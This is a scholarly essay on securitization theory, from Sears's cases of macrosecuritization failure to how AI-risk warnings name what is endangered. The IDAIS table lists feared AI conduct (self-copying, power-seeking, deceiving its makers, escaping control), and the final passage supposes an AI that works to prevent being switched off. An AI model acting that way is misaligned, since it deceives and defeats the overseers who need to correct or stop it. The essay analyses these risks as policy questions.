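Buzan and Wæver built their theory around what they called the middle level of world politics, where states, nations and similar groups deal with one another. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* explains why most security claims belong to this level. Groups find it easy to treat each other as threats. If India's army holds an exercise near the border, Pakistan's generals can cite it as a threat, and India's generals can then cite Pakistan's response. Individuals and humanity have no such rival, and they also lack an audience. A woman who fears her neighbour can call the police but cannot get a parliament to suspend the law, and when a scientist warns mankind, nobody in particular has to respond.

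The two scholars thought their earlier work had overlooked securitization above the middle level. In a macrosecuritization, the thing to be protected is larger than a state, and smaller security claims are grouped under a single heading. The Cold War was a macrosecuritization that lasted forty years. Each side claimed to defend a way of life that would suit all humanity, and conflicts in Greece, Korea and Cuba became parts of one struggle. A ruler facing a local rebellion could get weapons from Washington by describing the rebels as communists.

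Buzan and Wæver called the resulting pattern of linked claims a "security constellation". Such claims can affect very small communities. In 1951 Denmark, as a member of NATO, gave up some control over its own territory for the defence of the West by agreeing to a large American air base at Thule in north-west Greenland. Two years later the Danish authorities moved more than a hundred Inughuit out of their village beside the base at a few days' notice, and the hunters among them lost much of their hunting ground.

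Most macrosecuritizations aim to protect something other than humanity's survival. Some defend a creed that its believers offer to everybody, such as liberalism, communism or Islam. Others claim the world for a group they consider superior, as Nazism did, or defend an institution that many states share, such as open trade. Only claims about physical dangers to the whole planet, such as nuclear war and global warming, concern everyone's survival. In practice, the distinction is easy to miss. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on a web forum for effective altruists, observes that a state defending a universal creed can behave exactly like a state defending itself, as both superpowers did in the Cold War.

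### Sears's ten cases

Nathan Sears proposed "existential security" in 2020 and then asked why states so rarely act on it. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died five months later.

Sears studied what he called "macrosecuritization failure". *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes his definition, under which failure occurs when a credible speaker warns that a danger could destroy humanity and presents extraordinary measures as the way to survive, but states do not respond strongly enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger". He applied the concept to ten cases. The last column of the table adds what happened after each one.

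| Case | Sears's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Nine states have them, far fewer than governments feared in the 1960s |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | A 1972 treaty bans them but provides no inspectors |
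| Ozone hole | At least partial success | States stopped making nearly all the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | The superpowers cut their arsenals from 1987 onwards |
| Global warming | Failure | Emissions kept rising |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | A 2017 treaty bans them, but no nuclear state has joined |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | No binding global limits |
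| Climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared an emergency, but few governments took emergency measures |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | States fully met none of the twenty targets they had set for 2020 |

Taken literally, the definition counts a case as a success only if states did enough to make humankind secure. Nuclear winter would not count, since about 12,000 warheads remain. The cases seem to be sorted by an easier test, described in Belfield's *Nathan Sears*, of whether the great powers came to agree that a danger was existential and required extraordinary action.

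Sears concluded that agreement or rivalry among the great powers decides the result. This has a material basis, because he also proposed counting a state as a great power only if it could by itself endanger humanity, which left the United States, Russia and China. Within each of these governments two ways of describing a danger compete. "Humanity securitization" presents the weapon or the warming as the threat and calls for mutual restraint. "National securitization" presents a rival state as the threat and calls for superiority over it. When the national version wins, in the words of the dissertation's abstract, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract, which names three influences on the contest:

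- how stable the balance of power between states is;
- how much power the people making each argument have at home;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the danger.

Part of this conclusion is true almost by definition. If success means that the great powers agree to take extraordinary action, their agreement cannot also explain success. The claim about the two descriptions is more informative because it could be false. Governments might call a danger a threat to mankind and do nothing about it, or reduce it for purely selfish reasons, and both have happened.

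### Atomic energy, 1946

American leaders knew early that the atomic bomb might endanger everyone. On 25 April 1945, three months before the first test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Truman in a memorandum that if such weapons spread, "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (Mian and Pelopidas 2022). In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose how to rid the world of atomic weapons.

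To help prepare the American position, Dean Acheson of the State Department enlisted a small group led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Their report, published in March 1946, started from the technical problem that a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make most of what a bomb needs. If each country ran its own plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to guess at its intentions, and would probably do so too late.

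The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that no country should run such plants. An international authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and operate every dangerous plant, while countries kept safer activities such as medical research. Inspectors would no longer need to judge motives, because any government caught mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

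Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", the line that opens Lewis-Jones's article on the world's failure to establish existential security. Baruch had added to the plan guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson thought this addition pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war regardless of the treaty's terms, and it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse.

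Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan, and in December the commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

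Both sides used the language of national security. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini in front of invited Soviet observers. The previous August, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at Nottingham, argues in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

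Yet the two plans also show why leaders who cared equally about everyone might have failed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign officials, revealing where its most important factories were while the Americans still had bombs to drop on them. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was arming. An American president who thought only of humanity could reasonably have refused Gromyko's plan, because a world in which Stalin alone had the bomb might have been no safer.

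In the following decades the superpowers agreed on smaller measures. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) mentions test bans and prohibitions on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. These measures were valuable, but they mostly kept the weapons out of places where neither side yet depended on them.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew.

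In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer. It committed them to research and cooperation but didn't require them to cut their use of the chemicals that damage ozone. Two months later three British scientists reported that the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. At Montreal in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. By 1990 the evidence was much stronger, and governments agreed to end production and set up a fund to help poorer countries change over. China and India then joined.

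Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and people in Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun.

The treaty is the best example Sears had of great powers protecting humanity, but it fits his explanation less well than it seems. Much of the American argument was about individuals. *Ecological Security* credits fear of skin cancer and cataracts with pushing the environment up the political agenda. The treaty also served the national interest. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing cancer deaths. Even if no other country had acted,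 American cuts alone would have been worth many times what they cost. A government that cared only about American citizens would therefore have signed the treaty, and the Reagan administration signed it despite disliking regulation.

It is also doubtful that this was securitization. Diplomats and environment officials negotiated the treaty, companies lobbied, and parliaments ratified it. In Wæver's terms this looks like ordinary politics, except for the trade restrictions, which were unusual but hardly emergency powers. If so, the clearest success on the list came from ordinary politics, which his theory contrasts with security.

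### Biological weapons, climate and pandemics

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons everywhere. Nixon spoke publicly of mankind, but his reasons were largely national. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and a ban would discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Belfield reasonably asks whether this should count as a success. The treaty probably made such weapons seem more shameful, and no government now admits to having them. But the United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001, and the convention still had no inspectors in September 2025, when Donald Trump promised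 the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to verify the ban with the help of AI.

Few dangers have more official recognition as a threat to everyone than climate change. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice called it "an existential problem of planetary proportions" and advised that states have legal duties to act. Yet official recognition has not been enough to bring emissions down. Fossil fuels produced about two-thirds more carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 1990. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and Trump announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention on which that agreement is based.

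In *Climate Change and Global Security*, the legal scholar Craig Martin (2022) argues that treating climate change as a national threat can do harm. He expects a defence ministry that does so to prepare for migrants from neighbouring countries and wars there, and to spend on adapting its own country before cutting emissions, which would mostly benefit other countries. Martin would instead make all humanity the referent object and involve the UN Security Council, which can order states to act together. But the Council is an unpromising place to start, because in December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that asked for little more than regular attention to how climate change affects conflicts.

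McDonald compares climate change with terrorism in *Emergency measures*. Climate change is the more fundamental threat to life, but terrorism rose much higher on Western security agendas early in this century. Buzan and Wæver's account helps explain why, since al-Qaeda was a hostile group with a leader and demands, while carbon dioxide is a by-product of everyday activities such as driving.

Pandemics are not among Sears's ten cases, although Covid-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021. According to an article on the website Think Global Health, American officials rarely called foreign disease a national security threat during the Cold War. Doing so later became orthodox in Washington, but the approach failed, according to the article. When Covid came, rich countries bought up the first vaccines. The Security Council didn't pass a resolution until July 2020, partly because the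 United States and China disagreed over whether it could mention the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left its hardest question, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The United States took no part and left the WHO in January 2026.

Governments eradicated smallpox through a health programme, without treating it as a threat to all humanity. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, the United States provided money and many of the leading staff, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The two hostile superpowers cooperated on the programme without coming to trust each other, and the Soviet Union was also producing smallpox as a weapon.

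### Substitutes, producers and inspectors

Perhaps governments protect humanity when doing so is cheap and easy, and how they describe the danger matters little. The table compares four cases on the conditions people most often suggest.

| | Affordable alternative | Main producers | Detecting cheats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | None that either side trusted | One country, soon two | Hard without inspectors everywhere | Arms race |
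| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nuclear weapons, for those who had them | A few governments | Hard | A ban, and a secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone, 1987 | For most uses, within a few years | A small number of chemical companies | Easy | Near-complete phase-out |
| Climate, since 1992 | Few at first, many now | Almost every country | Fairly easy | Emissions higher than in 1992 |

Having few producers is not enough to secure agreement, because nuclear weapons had the fewest in 1946, when states failed to agree on controlling them. Easy detection is not enough either. Governments can estimate each other's carbon emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but this has not made them cut emissions. Detection did help to keep the ozone treaty working. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples taken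 in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. A hidden nuclear bomb factory would be harder to detect this way because it releases much less into the air.

The availability of an affordable alternative is the explanation that fits all four cases best. Unlike Sears's theory, it also predicts that emissions could fall even while the great powers are quarrelling, provided clean energy is cheap enough. China's emissions have been roughly level since early 2024, largely because of solar power, wind power and electric cars, and its leaders promote these industries at least as much for national strength as for the planet. A few more years of data should show whether emissions stay level.

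Sears replies, reasonably, that alternatives do not appear on their own. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, gave up most of its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. If the warnings about ozone made the treaty likely, they also helped to produce the substitutes, so the cheap solution was partly a result of taking the danger seriously.

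Sears's ten cases are too few to settle the matter. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they cover only six dangers. Four yes-or-no conditions (framing, alternatives, producers and detection) can combine in sixteen ways, and most of those combinations have never occurred. Sears also looked only at dangers that someone had called a threat to humanity, which leaves out successes achieved without that warning, such as the eradication of smallpox.

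The best evidence that framing matters comes from the change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Nuclear weapons were as useful to Moscow in 1987 as they had been in 1984, before he took power. Gorbachev talked about the survival of mankind from early on, and later said that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him. He accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused, and in 1987 he and Reagan agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The troubled Soviet economy also gave him a selfish reason to want cuts, though earlier leaders had kept building despite economic trouble. But the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

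Belfield suggests an omitted counterexample, the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences. Each feared that the other might strike first if it felt safe from retaliation. The treaty made both countries, and probably everybody else, somewhat safer for thirty years. It relied on nuclear deterrence and did not require either government to put humanity before itself.

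### Why nuclear weapons stayed

Sears's theory explains more about why states fail to stop a danger than about why they go on living with it. Rendall's 2026 article builds on it to explain how a dangerous technology becomes permanent. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone and whether it needed extraordinary measures. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on nuclear weapons, which had made the weapons hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, the general problem that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows it needs controlling.

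Rendall adds that nuclear weapons seem to involve a trade-off, since many people believe they make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence ever failed. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), he had called deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the present generation gets most of the benefits and later ones bear much of the expected harm.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year and each leader serves eight years. Any one leader has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without a nuclear war, but the chance of avoiding one through twenty-five leaders, or two hundred years, is only 37 per cent. Every leader faces the same odds and so has the same reason to leave the problem to a successor. Voters are unlikely to object. Although Rendall cites surveys in which Americans and Russians thought nuclear war surprisingly likely, other surveys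 suggest few people name it among their country's main problems, partly because they think they can do nothing about it.

He expects the same pattern if governments start spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying would make each year more comfortable and reduce the pressure to cut emissions. If a war or a pandemic then interrupted it, the warming it had masked would arrive all at once.

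CFCs are a useful test of this argument because governments phased them out even though they were deeply locked in. By 1974 they had been on the market for more than forty years, and whole industries depended on them. It probably helped that no country relied on CFCs to deter its enemies, and that people could replace a CFC refrigerator with one that worked without them. Commercial lock-in seems much easier to undo than military lock-in.

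Lewis-Jones gives a different reason why nuclear states do not disarm. He argues that they want a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call "ontological security", as well as survival. Nuclear weapons have become part of that identity, so disarmament feels like a threat even where it would make a country safer. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, gave an early example in October 1946, while the UN commission was still discussing Baruch's plan. Tired of being talked down to by the Americans, he told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb "with a bloody Union Jack on top of it".

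Pride clearly played a part in Bevin's demand, but it is hard to separate from fear. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Its white government was about to give up power and wanted to be respectable again, which supports Lewis-Jones's argument. But Cuban troops were also leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, which supports the older view that states arm against enemies. Lewis-Jones thinks identity could help disarmament, because threatening to burn cities contradicts a democracy's idea of itself. He recommends repairing relations between the great powers and returning to the "common security" that Palme's commission proposed in 1982. This is a sensible aim, but it requires the great powers to trust each other, and their lack of trust is the problem to be solved.

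Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, trace the difficulty to how states think about time. A warning that humanity may end implies that the future is limited, whereas sovereign states assume that they and the world will continue indefinitely. Their officials therefore tend to "eternalize" a danger, or treat it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the 1940s debates over atomic energy and in climate diplomacy between 1987 and 1992.

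The climate documents of those years show the change from treating warming as an emergency to treating it as a condition to manage. In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto compared the possible consequences of warming to those of a global nuclear war and called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The convention that governments signed in 1992 aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, slowly enough for economic development to continue, and set no binding cuts.

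Uchaev and Kvartalnov consider every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change (to have them treated as threats to all humanity) a failure, whereas Sears saw partial success on nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute the failures to the state system's assumptions about the future. That explanation may be too strong, because governments in the same system, with the same assumptions, agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs. Something else must explain why they treated CFCs so differently from carbon dioxide, and the most obvious candidate is the price of replacing each gas.

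## How warnings about AI name what is in danger

When Sears counted AI among the failures in 2022, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few governments had paid attention to warnings that AI might end the human species. Scientists, companies and officials have issued many warnings since, but they disagree about whether AI endangers the species, a country, an alliance or particular people.

### A sentence about extinction

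On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A post announcing the launch, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that no Meta executives had signed.

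The sentence does not specify whose extinction it means. Most readers will assume it is humanity's. But pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people without ending the species, so someone who cares only about people now alive can agree with the sentence as easily as someone who cares about the next billion years. This vagueness probably helped the organisers collect signatures. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers also kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

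In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters polled agreed with the same wording, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither figure shows whether respondents were thinking of humanity, their country or their own families.

### Five meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who issue joint statements. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the dialogues in 2023.

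| Meeting | What is in danger | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Humanity | AI that escapes human control, and people who misuse AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Humanity | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps to build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | "All of humanity" | Loss of control, and misuse |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Human control over AI | AI that does not do what people intend |
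| London, April 2026 | Infrastructure, national security and societies | Terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI |

At the Oxford meeting, the scientists said that AI might pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their statement also recommended that governments require companies to register powerful models (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). In Beijing, they recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avoid nuclear catastrophe (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). They presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global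 Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asked states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI's capabilities. Participants at the Shanghai meeting called for AI to remain under human control (Yicai Global, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

The emphasis changed in London, where the scientists warned that people with very little capacity of their own would gain some state-level cyberattack powers within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The English text that Tsinghua University had published a week earlier never uses the word "humanity", and it mentions loss of control over AI only in the closing paragraph, among the dangers still to come.

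The scientists had chosen a narrower subject for the meeting, and cyberattacks were the more immediate danger, so they may not have changed their minds about extinction. The new wording also suits governments better, because the United States and China each have agencies to stop terrorists from attacking hospitals and power grids, but neither has an agency for protecting humanity as a whole.

### Aschenbrenner and his critics

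Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the book-length essay "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, would arrive soon, and he expected it to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He wanted the American government to take charge of a project to build superintelligence before China did. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI would arrive soon.

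Gideon Futerman replied six weeks later in *Against Aschenbrenner*, on a forum for effective altruists. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to a danger AI posed to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He sometimes wrote of defending the "free world", but Futerman thought this would lead to the same policies as defending the United States.

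Word counts are weak evidence because they don't show whether something is a person's goal or a means of reaching it. Judged by word counts, the London statement would be less concerned with humanity than Aschenbrenner's essay was. Futerman had better evidence in Aschenbrenner's greatest fear, which was that China or another adversary might steal an AI capable of doing AI research just before such systems began to improve themselves very quickly. The danger there comes from the thief as much as from the AI.

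In his larger argument, Futerman used Sears's theory that dangers to humanity go unsolved when governments treat them as contests between nations. He argued that if officials believed their country's survival depended on building superintelligence first, they would stop considering a pause or a joint international project. He also saw a risk of war. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. Futerman thought this danger gave both sides a reason to agree not to build it.

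Stephen Clare, commenting on the forum, objected that Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between stories and neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty but rejected it because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and race ahead. He had also said he wanted democracies to win partly because he did not know what the right values were and hoped democracies would let different values flourish. Futerman admitted he had missed the passage about treaties, but replied that putting the nation first would have the same effects whatever the motive.

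Another commenter pointed out that Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could be made safe, given some time. A lead of one or two years over China would let the Americans spend perhaps six extra months on safety at the crucial stage. On these assumptions, an American lead is a way to protect humanity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a race with a comfortable American lead has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for humanity. A treaty that everyone kept would reduce the chance to 5 per cent, but one that somebody secretly broke would raise it to 40 per cent. The treaty would be safer than the race only if the chance of everyone keeping it were above about 57 per cent. Two people who cared equally about humanity could disagree about that chance, and so about Aschenbrenner's plan.

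Futerman's best point is that a treaty becomes less likely to hold if influential people keep telling both governments that a race is inevitable. Another commenter doubted that rhetoric mattered this much compared with military and economic incentives. Clare came to agree that Aschenbrenner had been far too dismissive of cooperation. But he still wanted an argument that a race was more dangerous than an attempt at cooperation, since the attempt might spread the technology or entrench dictatorships. Neither essay makes that argument in enough detail to settle the matter.

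### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wider range of warnings. They chose 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They used the software Atlas.ti to tag passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

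They used the counts to tell threat-based texts from risk-based ones, following Corry's distinction. The clearest contrast was between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes in the report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and 20.32 per cent. They also counted 696 references to China in the report.

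Yet both documents were concerned with the security of the United States, even though Biden's officials thought about the danger differently from the commission.

Warnings from the technical groups, by contrast, mostly named humanity as what was in danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted the extinction sentence and the first three IDAIS statements among these warnings, and treated Aschenbrenner as an exception. Even a press article that dismissed talk of extinction described AI's lesser risks as dangers to people everywhere. In one government text, a 2024 speech, Secretary of State Antony Blinken named nothing to protect, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the speech as ordinary politics.

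Their explanation for the split within government is uncertain. Security bodies may talk about threats because that is their job, or the difference may reflect the president in office, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term. With so few texts, the two explanations are hard to separate. A 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI mostly took the risk-based approach, which counts slightly against the second. A document's subject also matters. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the codes in a report for Congress titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

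The finding about technical groups is also weaker than it looks. Three of the statements came from IDAIS meetings, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count as American although Chinese scientists helped to found them. Scientists from rival countries could hardly sign a statement that put one country first. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the extinction sentence threat-based, but it uses the word "risk" twice, never uses "threat", and asks for no special powers. They don't report testing whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. They also thank Futerman for his comments, so their agreement with him about Aschenbrenner is not entirely independent.

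Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how people describe the threat and what they do about it. A government that made AI companies block help with biological weapons would make other countries safer too, even if it only wanted to protect its own citizens.

### "Safety" in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Governments can also use the same word while protecting different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a computer to measure which words appear near "safety" in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and gave every pair of words a score:

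ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Suppose "safety" is in 10 per cent of windows, "health" is in 5 per cent, and both are in 2 per cent. By chance, they would appear together in 0.5 per cent, so the score is ln 4 divided by −ln 0.02, or about 0.35.

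| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Closest words to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |
| How the government treats AI, in Guo and Zhang's view | As a product to certify | As a system to make reliable | As infrastructure to keep stable |

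Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that agreeing on principles will not fix this. Their results suggest that European officials are thinking of people whose health or rights a product might damage, while Chinese officials are thinking of social order. The words associated with "safety" in the American texts describe a well-made machine without indicating whom it should protect. Neither "humanity" nor "extinction" is among the twenty words closest to "safety" in any of the three sets of texts.

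The American result is fragile because "robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping windows, the number that a single use of the word would produce, while "health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the Chinese result may come from the language, since *anquan* covers both safety and security and would be widely connected whatever the policy.

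China's position may be changing as well. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in 2026 that people might lose control of AI, his first known mention of that danger. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal seemed to use "human control" broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power. It is therefore unclear whether Xi, like the scientists who met in Beijing, fears that an AI system might act against everyone's wishes.

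### Extinction or present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", a phrase that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. The harms that concern these editors and other critics mostly affect individuals. For example, a biased program turns down a qualified applicant, or someone uses AI to make fake pornography of a classmate. These harms don't endanger the species, so anyone who thinks only about humanity's survival may overlook them.

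*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It accepts that extinction deserves some attention but asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk. Misinformation campaigns did damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

The dispute is only partly about humanity versus individuals, because extinction would kill every individual. Even someone who cares only about living people should worry about extinction unless the chance of it is very small, as many critics think it is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They recommended studying who owns AI, who depends on it and how institutions use it. But they covered only papers in two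 academic databases, and they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. Their review therefore does not show that the best arguments elsewhere are weak.

The two kinds of danger may also be connected. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent expected catastrophe to come from slow, accumulating harms to society and thought the idea that a rogue AI would cause it was a misconception. Another thought the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". People with these views could support many of the same rules as people who fear extinction.

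Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a danger to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

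The headlines about existential danger made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

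These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or lost jobs. They do not show whether the same is true in a parliament or a research foundation. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

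Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who took the question literally and cared about humanity should have rated human extinction far worse than biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top. Many people may also judge AI by what it might do to them and those they know.

### AI as humanity's enemy

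Schmitt said that humanity has no enemy on this planet, and Wæver described security as a contest of wills, which a virus cannot take part in. AI might be different, because a system that pursued a goal, foresaw that people would try to switch it off and worked to prevent this would be resisting them, which carbon dioxide cannot do. It could resist without being conscious or hating anyone.

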